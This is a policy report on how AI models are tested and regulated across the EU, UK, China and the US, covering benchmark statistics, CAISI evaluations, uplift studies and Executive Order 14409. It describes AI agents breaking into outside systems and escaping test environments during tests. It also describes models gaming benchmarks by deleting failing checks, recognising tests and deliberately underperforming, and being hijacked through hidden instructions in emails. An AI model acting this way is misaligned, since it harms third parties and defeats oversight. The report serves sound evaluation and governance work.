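The Code sets conditions for these tests but does not prescribe particular tests. The results must be scientifically sound, reproducible, and relevant to how people will use the model outside the laboratory. Testers must draw out the model's full abilities, which the Code calls elicitation, for example by allowing it the tools and attempts that a real attacker could give it. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly.

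The developer must also define the levels of capability that would make a risk unacceptable, decide whether the model is below them with a margin for error, and explain both in a report to the Commission's AI Office. It generally has to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available.

The Code therefore standardises how developers argue that a model is safe, but lets them choose most of the tests and the pass marks, so their scores may not be comparable. Other parts of the Code are also open to interpretation, such as the commitment to assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to what this commitment means.

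Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code in 2025, but Meta refused. It argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act. The Commission replied that signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign still have to show that they meet the Act's requirements.

By contrast, The Future Society and other civil society groups objected in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

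### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, order access to a model, test the model directly or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulation in force since August 10 sets out how developers must give access and how the Commission selects experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

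The EU had earlier waited months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported in September. The AI Office also has few people for this work. Earlier in the year, only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández.

The Commission used its new powers for the first time that August. It sent leading developers questions about security, safety and copyright, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, later said the requests also covered external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

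OpenAI and Anthropic received requests after their AI agents broke into other organisations' systems during tests that summer. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter called for the Commission to follow up with its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

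The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the tests. Virkkunen replied that the existing rules are adequate to deal with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). A company would find it harder to use the exemption if it was testing a model it already sold. But if the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the AI Office could examine the test results for a finished product but could do little about a dangerous test.

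### The United Kingdom's code for AI security

The British government has concentrated on the security of AI systems. On January 31, 2025, after a public consultation in 2024, it published a voluntary code of practice with thirteen principles. It planned from the start to base a global standard on the code, and took it to ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute. The UK has more influence there than in the EU's legislative process, because ETSI is not an EU body and British companies and agencies can be members.

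ETSI published the text in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223, which needed only the approval of the ETSI committee that wrote it. National standards bodies then voted on a revised version, which ETSI published as a full European standard, EN 304 223, that December. The text went from government code to European standard in about eleven months.

EN 304 223 covers an AI system from its design to its retirement. Under its testing principle, developers must assess the security of every model they release, and the organisation that operates a system must test it before use. They should preferably use independent testers with relevant skills. Developers should also check that people can't use a model's answers to reconstruct confidential parts of the model or its training data. The standard does not specify how many attacks to try or what share of them may succeed.

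A company that follows EN 304 223 gets no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards that provide it. A British company that sells a high-risk system in the EU therefore needs to look at the standards from their joint committee, JTC 21, as well. BSI, the UK's national standards body, has published one of these, EN 18286, as a British Standard.

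### How the security code for devices became law

The AI code follows the example of an earlier code for internet-connected consumer products, such as baby monitors and smart speakers. The government published that code, which also had thirteen principles, in October 2018. ETSI turned it into a technical specification in February 2019 and a European standard, EN 303 645, in June 2020. Parliament passed a law covering these products in December 2022, and its duties took effect on April 29, 2024, five and a half years after the code was published.

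Only three of the principles became compulsory. Manufacturers may not give all their devices the same default password or one that is easy to guess. They must tell people how to report security flaws, and must state how long they will provide security updates. A manufacturer can comply by following the relevant parts of EN 303 645. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

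The UK government legislated because too many manufacturers ignored the voluntary code. It could do the same for AI, but choosing which principles to enforce would be harder. An inspector can buy two baby monitors and see whether they have the same password, but to check whether a company has tested its model properly, the inspector would first need to know what a proper test is. Duties to keep records or tell customers about test results are probably the easiest parts of the AI code to turn into law.

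Companies that responded to the government's consultation generally supported the AI code, but some worried about the cost for small developers and about overlap with other standards. The government published a guide with examples of how different organisations could comply. People who want stronger regulation object that a voluntary code changes little at careless companies, and that a secure model may still be biased or dangerous. The government can answer that UK AISI deals with dangerous capabilities and that the code for devices was also voluntary at first, although the law that followed took years.

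### China's question bank

China has the most specific requirements for testing a model's answers. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice, this requirement covers most chatbots. In February 2024, TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a document explaining what the assessment should contain. GB/T 45654, a national standard with largely the same tests, replaced it in November 2025.

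TC260 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first covers content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the state, as well as terrorism and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for sensitive uses such as medicine.

The company must write a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all 31 risks. It then draws at least 1,000 questions from the bank, puts them to the model and checks the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable, so a model can pass with up to 100 bad answers to 1,000 questions.

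Two more question banks, of at least 500 questions each, test when the model refuses to answer. One contains questions that the model should refuse. The company samples at least 300 of them, and the model must refuse at least 95% of the sample. The other contains questions that the model should answer, on topics such as China's political system, history and culture, and people's gender, age and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample of 300. Without this limit, a company could pass the first test with a model that refused everything.

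The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it, and submits the results with its filing. The provincial internet regulator examines the application and usually tests the model before the national regulator makes the final decision. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process. A company that builds its service on an approved model usually goes through a simpler registration.

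The letters GB/T mean that the standard is formally only a recommendation. But a company that cannot show the required results is unlikely to get through the filing process, which it must complete before it can legally launch. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, gives this system more political weight. It adds the law's first mention of AI and calls for better ethical rules and stronger risk monitoring, assessment and supervision, but it contains no tests.

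Human rights groups criticise the Chinese requirements as censorship, since a model may fail for giving a truthful answer about politics. Chinese officials reply that the rules protect national security and the public's rights and support the industry's development. The limit on refusals doesn't remove the objection, because it stops a model from avoiding questions about the political system but still requires answers that are acceptable to the authorities.

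Companies have complained about the cost and the wait, and the simpler registration addresses some of these complaints. Each company also writes its own test questions, so it could choose easy ones or train its model on them. The regulator's own tests reduce this problem, but the public can't see them. The question bank also barely covers frontier risks. TC260 discusses weapons and loss of control in a separate framework, updated in September 2025, which is only guidance and has no pass marks.

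### The routes compared

Times in the table run from the first formal request, code or regulation, except for the EU Code of Practice, where they run from the start of drafting.

| Route | Who orders it | Who drafts it | Time taken | Legal effect | What is tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | European Commission | JTC 21, the joint committee of CEN and CENELEC | Almost 3 years and 5 months to the first citation, with most standards unfinished | Presumption of conformity | So far, the company's procedures. Drafts deal with risk, security and logging. |
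| EU, general-purpose models | European Commission, under the AI Act | Independent experts | About 9 months | A way to show compliance, without the presumption | Dangerous capabilities, with methods and limits that the developer chooses |
| UK, AI security | British government | Government, then ETSI | About 11 months to a European standard | Voluntary | The security of models and systems, with no pass mark |
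| UK, consumer devices | British government, then Parliament | Government, then ETSI | 5½ years to a law in force | Three duties are compulsory | Passwords, reporting of flaws and information on updates |
| China, generative AI | National internet regulator | TC260 | About 7 months to the first document, 21 months to a national standard | Formally voluntary, but needed in practice for filing | The model's answers and refusals, with fixed pass marks |

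## What a standard test measures

Chinese regulators can check fairly easily whether a chatbot gave acceptable answers to 90% of a list of questions. It is harder to infer from that score how the chatbot would answer other questions, or what it could help a determined attacker do. AI 800-2, NIST's draft on automated benchmarks, gives advice for each stage of a test, and a mistake at any stage can make the final score misleading.

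### Choosing what to measure

Under AI 800-2, testers begin by writing down what they want to measure and how the results will be used (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*). For example, a bank choosing a customer service chatbot mostly needs to know how it typically performs, while a government worried about cyberattacks needs to know the most a model can do, even if it does so only occasionally.

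It also matters whether a test measures ability or behaviour. A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as write a working attack on a web browser. A propensity test measures how likely the model is to behave in a certain way, such as refusing to help with the attack. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) classes safety tests as propensity tests and sums them up with the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" A very capable model could do well on such a test while a weak one does badly.

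The tester then looks for tasks, and AI 800-2 asks them to document whether each benchmark measures the ability they care about directly or is only a proxy for it. Most tests of hacking are proxies, because testers can't lawfully have a model attack companies that haven't agreed to it. Testers often use "capture the flag" exercises instead, in which the model tries to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. These exercises always have a solution, and usually nobody is defending the system, so a high score may overstate what the model could do to a well-run company.

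According to Smith, NIST considers automated benchmarks most suitable for tasks that are structured, easy to verify and stable over time, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective or involve people. This tempts testers to measure whatever a computer can score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and recommends deciding explicitly whether automatic scoring would distort what the test is supposed to measure.

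Many benchmarks are weak on these points. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found that few used statistical tests to compare models and nearly all had some weakness in validity. Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton University researchers found grading errors in a well-known customer service benchmark that made some AI agents look overconfident when they had solved the task.

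### Drawing out the model's full ability

The next step is to design the protocol, the full set of procedures for the test. NIST wants protocols to allow fair comparisons between models, resemble real use, control costs and, where the objective calls for it, get the best performance out of the model. Fair comparison and best performance can conflict, because giving every model the same instructions seems fair but may suit one model better than another.

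The International Network scores every model the same way but allows different instructions when a test aims to find out what each model can do. CAISI did this when it tested the Chinese model GLM-5.2, using a prompt that the developer, Z.ai, recommends for mathematics. Without that prompt, the scores were 5–10% lower.

Testers usually find good settings by trial and error. They reword the instructions, let the model reason for longer or give it better tools, and see whether it does better. If they use the same questions for this and for the final score, they will partly fit the settings to those questions. The International Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into separate sets. With 200 questions, a tester might look closely at 4, adjust the settings on 146 and keep 50 unseen for the final run.

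A tester measuring dangerous capabilities may also need to switch off safeguards, because otherwise a refusal would look the same as an inability to do the task.

### Running and scoring the test

Small trial runs can catch bugs before the tester pays for the full test. The tester should then save complete logs and record the exact version of the model, the settings and the company that hosts it. The host matters because companies can offer nominally the same model with different limits, or in a compressed form that performs worse. A model can also give different answers to the same question, even with the setting meant to remove randomness, so testers should usually run each question several times.

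A computer can check a multiple-choice answer or a hidden piece of text exactly. Testers often use another language model to grade longer answers against a detailed marking scheme. That model can be wrong too, so the International Network recommends comparing its marks with those of human graders on a sample of answers.

The rule for combining several attempts can greatly change a model's score. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its average score is 30%. If the tester instead counts the task as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the expected score is 97%. The 30% figure is more useful to someone who needs the task done on the first try, and the 97% figure is more useful to someone defending against an attacker who can keep trying.

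### How uncertain a score is

AI 800-2 recommends reporting a standard error or confidence interval with each score. How to calculate these depends on what the score is meant to represent. NIST published a separate report on this, AI 800-3, in February 2026 and summarises it in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. A score can represent "benchmark accuracy", which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, or "generalised accuracy", which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

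A model might answer each of a benchmark's 200 questions five times, with a 90% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and a 30% chance for each of the other 100. Its expected score is 60% under either definition, but the uncertainty differs.

For the fixed set, the only source of uncertainty is that the model might have answered differently on another run. If *n* is the number of questions, *k* is the number of runs and *p* is the chance of a correct answer to a particular question, the formula is:

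standard error = √[average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*n* × *k*)]

Here *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.09 for the easy questions and 0.21 for the hard ones, so the average is 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by the 1,000 answers and taking the square root gives about 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points.

For the wider population, the tester might also have drawn a different set of questions, with more easy ones or more hard ones. The formula becomes:

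standard error = √[(variance of *p* between questions + average of *p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*]

Every question's *p* is 0.3 from the mean of 0.6, so the variance between questions is 0.09. The second term is 0.15 ÷ 5, or 0.03. Dividing the total of 0.12 by 200 and taking the square root gives about 0.024, or 2.4 points. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 58% to 62% for the fixed set and 55% to 65% for the wider population.

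The tester doesn't know the values of *p* and has to estimate them from the results. To estimate the standard error for the wider population, the tester averages the runs for each question, takes the standard deviation of those averages and divides it by √*n*. NIST warns that using this common method for the fixed set makes the result look less certain than it is.

The formulas also show how to spend a testing budget. The table keeps the same mix of easy and hard questions.

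| Test | Answers to pay for | Standard error, fixed set | Standard error, wider population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, 1 run | 200 | 2.7 points | 3.5 points |
| 200 questions, 5 runs | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |
| 200 questions, 50 runs | 10,000 | 0.4 points | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 questions, 1 run | 1,000 | 1.2 points | 1.5 points |

More runs can make the result for the fixed set of questions almost exact, but they improve the estimate for the wider population much less. The tester needs more questions to improve that estimate, and good questions are often expensive to write. Reserving most of them for adjusting the settings leaves fewer for the final run. With only 50 questions in that run, the standard error for the wider population would be 4.9 points.

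Even the larger standard error is calculated as if the questions resembled a random sample from some wider population, but benchmark writers usually pick questions because they are difficult or interesting. It also excludes the effect of wording the instructions differently, which AI 800-2 acknowledges can change the results.

### What mixed models add

AI 800-3 also demonstrates a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI testing, the generalised linear mixed model (GLMM). "Model" here means a set of equations, not an AI model. A simple version is:

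log[*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] = ability of the AI model − difficulty of the question

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The statistician estimates each AI model's ability and usually assumes that question difficulties follow a bell curve. Results from all the AI models then help estimate each question's difficulty, which often gives narrower confidence intervals than averaging does.

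NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it found that chemistry was especially hard for the models. The question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

A GLMM can also separate two kinds of variation that an average doesn't show. In another benchmark, the models scored about 83% on both a table-reading task and a logical fallacy task. They tended to get the same table questions right or wrong on each run, but were less consistent on the fallacy questions.

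This difference matters for reliability, which Princeton's researchers want NIST to cover, because an owner can keep an agent away from tasks that it always fails. In a study of 14 leading models, the researchers ran each task five times and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly.

The drawback of a GLMM is that it needs more assumptions. In the example with 200 questions, the difficulties fall into two clumps, so a bell curve would describe them badly. A statistician could discover this by checking how well the model fits the data, but one who skipped that check might report a confidence interval that was too narrow.

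### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In the final stage, AI 800-2 asks testers to share test details and avoid claims that the test doesn't support. CAISI's own published evaluations, mostly of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, show how this works in practice.

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and concluded that it was about eight months behind the leading American models. DeepSeek's own results had made the gap look closer to two months. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. The table gives some of the scores from that assessment, in percent with standard errors, beside those of GPT-5.5.

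| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4 ± 0.9 | No score | 40.7 ± 1.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3 ± 2.9 | 32 (estimated) | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 ± 4.5 | 43.8 ± 5.4 | 78.0 ± 2.6 |
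| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported software problems | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 73.6 ± 2.8 | 81.0 ± 1.8 |
| FrontierScience | Answer science olympiad problems | 74.5 ± 3.1 | 73.5 ± 3.1 | 79.0 ± 2.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 90.4 ± 2.1 | 95.5 ± 1.5 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve advanced high school mathematics problems | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 97.1 ± 1.2 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |

The measured gap between two models can depend heavily on the benchmark. GLM-5.2 scored 36 points below GPT-5.5 on PortBench but only 4.5 points below it on FrontierScience. The FrontierScience gap is about the size of its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

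To combine the benchmarks, CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing that closely resembles the simple GLMM above. It treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty. CAISI then converted ability to a scale on which a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any task were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had an even chance.

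CAISI then looked for the American model with a similar ability and compared release dates. The resulting gap in months is easy to understand, but it depends on which fields CAISI includes and how it weights them. The DeepSeek evaluation gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On hacking alone, GLM-5.2 matched a model four months older, rather than six.

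CAISI may also be biased, because its mission includes promoting American dominance in AI standards. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes it harder to pick ones that favour American models. But it wrote PortBench itself and has not released it, so outsiders can't check one of the largest gaps. DeepSeek V4 Pro also did badly on some tests that CAISI didn't write. On ARC-AGI-2, an abstract reasoning benchmark from a private foundation, it scored 46% against GPT-5.5's 79%. Bias in CAISI's own tests is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

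CAISI lists several other caveats. It estimated DeepSeek's capture-the-flag score from only some of the exercises. Its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in instructions, tools and computing limits. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers after checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' results, but the companies' services may behave differently.

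CAISI's reports sometimes cover more than ability. According to NIST, an earlier test of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English. CAISI also compared costs for DeepSeek V4 Pro and found it cheaper than the most similar American model on five of seven benchmarks.

### Cheating, recognition and saturation

A model can get a high score without doing the task as intended. The International Network lists examples such as searching for the answers online, deleting the checks that a program fails and finding a solution left in the test environment. Testers can cut off internet access, isolate the test environment and use another model to search the logs for cheating. These precautions can fail. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* recounts how OpenAI models escaped their test environment in 2026 and broke into Hugging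 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A tester who finds cheating shouldn't simply delete the result. A model that breaks out of a coding test has shown something about its hacking ability and its willingness to ignore limits, even though it hasn't shown that it can do the coding.

The developer can also spoil a test by accident if the questions end up in the model's training data. NIST's programme of tests on unseen data addresses this problem. The US government also classifies the cyber benchmark it uses to select models under Executive Order 14409. Secrecy protects the questions but makes it harder for other researchers to find mistakes in them.

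Test results can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them. A language model may recognise a test from an artificial-looking request, even if nobody programmed it to. A propensity test will then overstate the model's safety if it behaves better than usual, and a capability test will understate its abilities if it deliberately does badly. Some models write that they suspect a test, and testers can report how often this happens. But a model may recognise a test without writing so, and researchers don't yet have a good way to measure this.

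A benchmark is "saturated" when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. The mathematics benchmarks in CAISI's assessments are nearly saturated. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on OTIS-AIME 2025, with a standard error of zero. The error is zero only because the model got no problems wrong, so it doesn't show that the model would solve every similar problem. The benchmark has just 30 problems, and a model that failed on one similar problem in 20 would still have about a 21% chance of getting all 30 right on a single run.

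Testers can replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, but then they cannot directly compare new scores with old ones. If they have run some models on both benchmarks, they can use those results and item response theory to put the two on the same scale.

### Uplift studies

SP 2400-801, the draft NIST opened for comment in November 2026, covers uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task.

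The basic design comes from medical trials. Researchers randomly assign participants to a group that may use the model or to a control group. If the groups are large, this makes it unlikely that one is much more skilled than the other.

The control group should have whatever people would use without the model. The International Network gives internet search as an example of this "status quo". The choice strongly affects the result, since almost any model would look useful compared with a control group that had no information. The status quo is also becoming harder to define, because search engines now include AI-written answers and participants may secretly use a chatbot on their phones.

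The choice of participants depends on the threat. Tests with beginners can show whether a model gives many more people a dangerous skill, and tests with experts can show whether it helps people who are already close to being able to cause harm. Neither group will be quite like real attackers, who may be more motivated and have months to work. Participants with little experience of using the model may also fail to get its best results.

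A test should measure an outcome as close as possible to the harm in question. Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless task that requires similar skills. Written plans are easy to collect and grade, but a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman on CAISI's research blog, lists how to measure uplift in realistic laboratory work as one of the field's open questions.

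The research group Active Site ran a trial of this kind in the summer of 2025, with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. One group could use AI models and the internet, while a control group could use only the internet. Both groups attempted a series of biology tasks that together resembled the steps for producing a virus. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core steps, compared with about five in the control group (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. None of the differences was statistically significant.

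These results are reassuring about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but they don't rule out a moderate effect. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Narrowing that range requires many more people. A study needs about 200 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in success from 10% to 20%. By the time researchers publish a study that large, developers will probably have released better models.

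### Known answers and open-ended attacks

Cybersecurity has two very different traditions of testing, and AI tests borrow from both.

The first is the validation of cryptographic algorithms. A standard encryption method such as AES turns a given key and message into exactly one scrambled output. NIST can send a laboratory a set of inputs to run through a vendor's product, then compare the results with the correct ones. The product fails if any output is wrong. Passing shows that the product calculates AES correctly, but not that it is secure as a whole, since it might still store the key where a thief could read it.

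In a penetration test, a client hires people to break into its systems. After agreeing with the client on what they may attack, the testers look for weaknesses, try to exploit them and report what they find. The test has no list of correct answers, and as with red teaming of AI models, the result depends on the testers' skill and how much time they have.

Testers score multiple-choice benchmarks much as they score algorithm validation tests, but the two are less alike in what a good score shows. The AES specification defines the correct output for every possible input, and a correct program always produces it. Nobody has a specification of "scientific knowledge", and a model that answers a question correctly may fail when the question is reworded. AI benchmarks therefore need a standard error, whereas AES validation doesn't need one.

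Hacking benchmarks are only partly standardized. In ExploitBench, a computer checks which of 16 possible "flags" the model has captured for each flaw, so two laboratories should give the same attempt the same score. But the model can take any route to the flags, so the score also depends on the tools and time the laboratory allows.

Propensity tests resemble known-answer tests in having a list of requests and a marking scheme, but people can disagree about the right response, as they do about the political questions in China's question banks. Even for hacking, a model's response depends heavily on how the request is worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious requests CAISI gave it, but none of ten ExploitBench tasks that involved building real attacks.

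Red teaming is much closer to penetration testing. CAISI's work on "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads, shows why it matters whether an attacker can adapt. CAISI first tried 31 publicly known attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. It then used an automated system to develop attacks tailored to each model, and these worked better. GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

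Uplift studies don't fit either tradition well. Their statistical methods come from medicine, but their results, like those of penetration tests, depend heavily on who takes part and how much time they have.

A pass mark makes most sense for tests with known answers. For red teaming, a rule that "no attack may succeed" would reward companies for hiring weak testers. A standard could instead set minimum requirements for things such as the testers' qualifications, access to the model and hours worked, and require the company to report every successful attack. Somebody would still have to judge whether the testers were any good.

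## Testing the most capable models before release in the United States

CAISI also tests American models before their developers release them, but publishes much less about these tests than about its tests of Chinese models. Until June 2026, this testing was a fairly quiet arrangement between CAISI, a small scientific centre, and a few companies. Since then, the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, has become the main agency deciding which models need testing. The Commerce Department has also forced one developer to take its best models offline for nineteen days.

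### Agreements with five developers

The US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. CAISI later renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026.

The agreements let CAISI test a model before and after its public release and do research with the developer. By May 5, 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

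Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. Someone who stole the weights could probably train the refusals away, and these tests show the most a thief could get the model to do. CAISI can also test models in classified settings, where government experts can use secret information.

These experts come from the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which the institute formed in November 2024. By May 2026 the taskforce included more than ten agencies, according to NIST. They include the NSA, the National Institutes of Health, and the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security. Their staff can take part in an evaluation or comment on it, so CAISI does not have to hire its own specialists in nuclear weapons or virology.

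The agreements are voluntary, and NIST describes their purpose as sharing information and encouraging developers to improve their products. CAISI has no power to stop a release. The government did not publish the terms when it announced the agreements, so outsiders do not know how long CAISI gets with each model or what a developer must do about a bad result.

### What Executive Order 14409 added

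In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at hacking. Officials worried that criminals or foreign governments would use models like it to break into American systems. On June 2 President Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (Executive Office of the President, 2026). Most of the order is about defending computer networks, including through a new clearinghouse for software flaws, but Section 3 is about testing models.

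Section 3 required the Treasury, the Defense Department (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability within 60 days. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The threshold is secret too, though officials may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

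The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Grammatically, the word seems to refer to the choice of threshold, but the order names nobody else to decide whether a particular model is above it. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, reads the order as giving the director both jobs, and criticises having the same official set the standard and apply it.

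NIST has a small role. The departments must consult its director about the benchmark, but the order doesn't list him among the NSA's advisers on the determination. The order also leaves out most of what CAISI tests for. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had weak hacking abilities would not meet the definition of a covered frontier model, though CAISI could still test it under an agreement.

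The departments also had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. For example, a developer that finishes a model in early September could ask the government whether the model is covered. If the NSA decides that it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days. Meanwhile, the developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as security companies or power grid operators, which might receive the model in October and use it to find and fix their own weaknesses before attackers get it.

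The order sets no date for the public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the 30 days run only until the trusted partners get the model, although many news reports described them as a delay before the public gets it. The partners' head start could last for weeks or indefinitely. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or specify what happens if the government finds something alarming on day 29. Officials originally planned 90 days and shortened the period after the industry objected.

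Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

### Export controls on Anthropic, and a request to OpenAI

Ten days later, the Commerce Department restricted two models that Anthropic had just released, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It used export controls, not the executive order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an "is informed" letter to Anthropic on June 12. The department can use these letters to require a licence for a particular product without changing the published rules.

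The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring the models abroad or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). US export law generally treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. The legal basis was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

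The letter covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic cut off all its customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality. The export control therefore stopped sales within the United States as well.

DW reported that officials had found weaknesses that could let people misuse the models. In late June, officials let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, fix them and cooperate with the government. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on July 1.

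On June 26, while Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned an open launch but limited it at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day. On July 21, Google said that it too had given the government early access to a model, 3.5 Flash Cyber.

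All of this happened before the agencies had finished the framework. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), about 100 organisations had early access to restricted models by early August, but the government had published no criteria for choosing the organisations.

De Mooy, a policy consultant, also cites a report that the administration told CAISI in June to stop publishing its model assessments. CAISI still published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in July, so the instruction either had exceptions or did not last.

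### The framework stays secret

The White House said on August 3 that it had completed the framework by the deadline. It would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start to use it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft.

The next day, White House staff went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that some smaller firms also attended. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites Semafor's reporting that the White House generally left smaller and open-source developers out of its discussions. Only participating companies will get the details, so even allied governments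 have to guess at them (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports one leaked detail of the framework. Three people familiar with it said that it exempts open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In CAISI's tests, one such model, GLM-5.2, was only about four months behind American models on hacking. If that gap holds, a review of a closed American model gives defenders a few months to prepare before people can download a similar model, which nobody can then recall.

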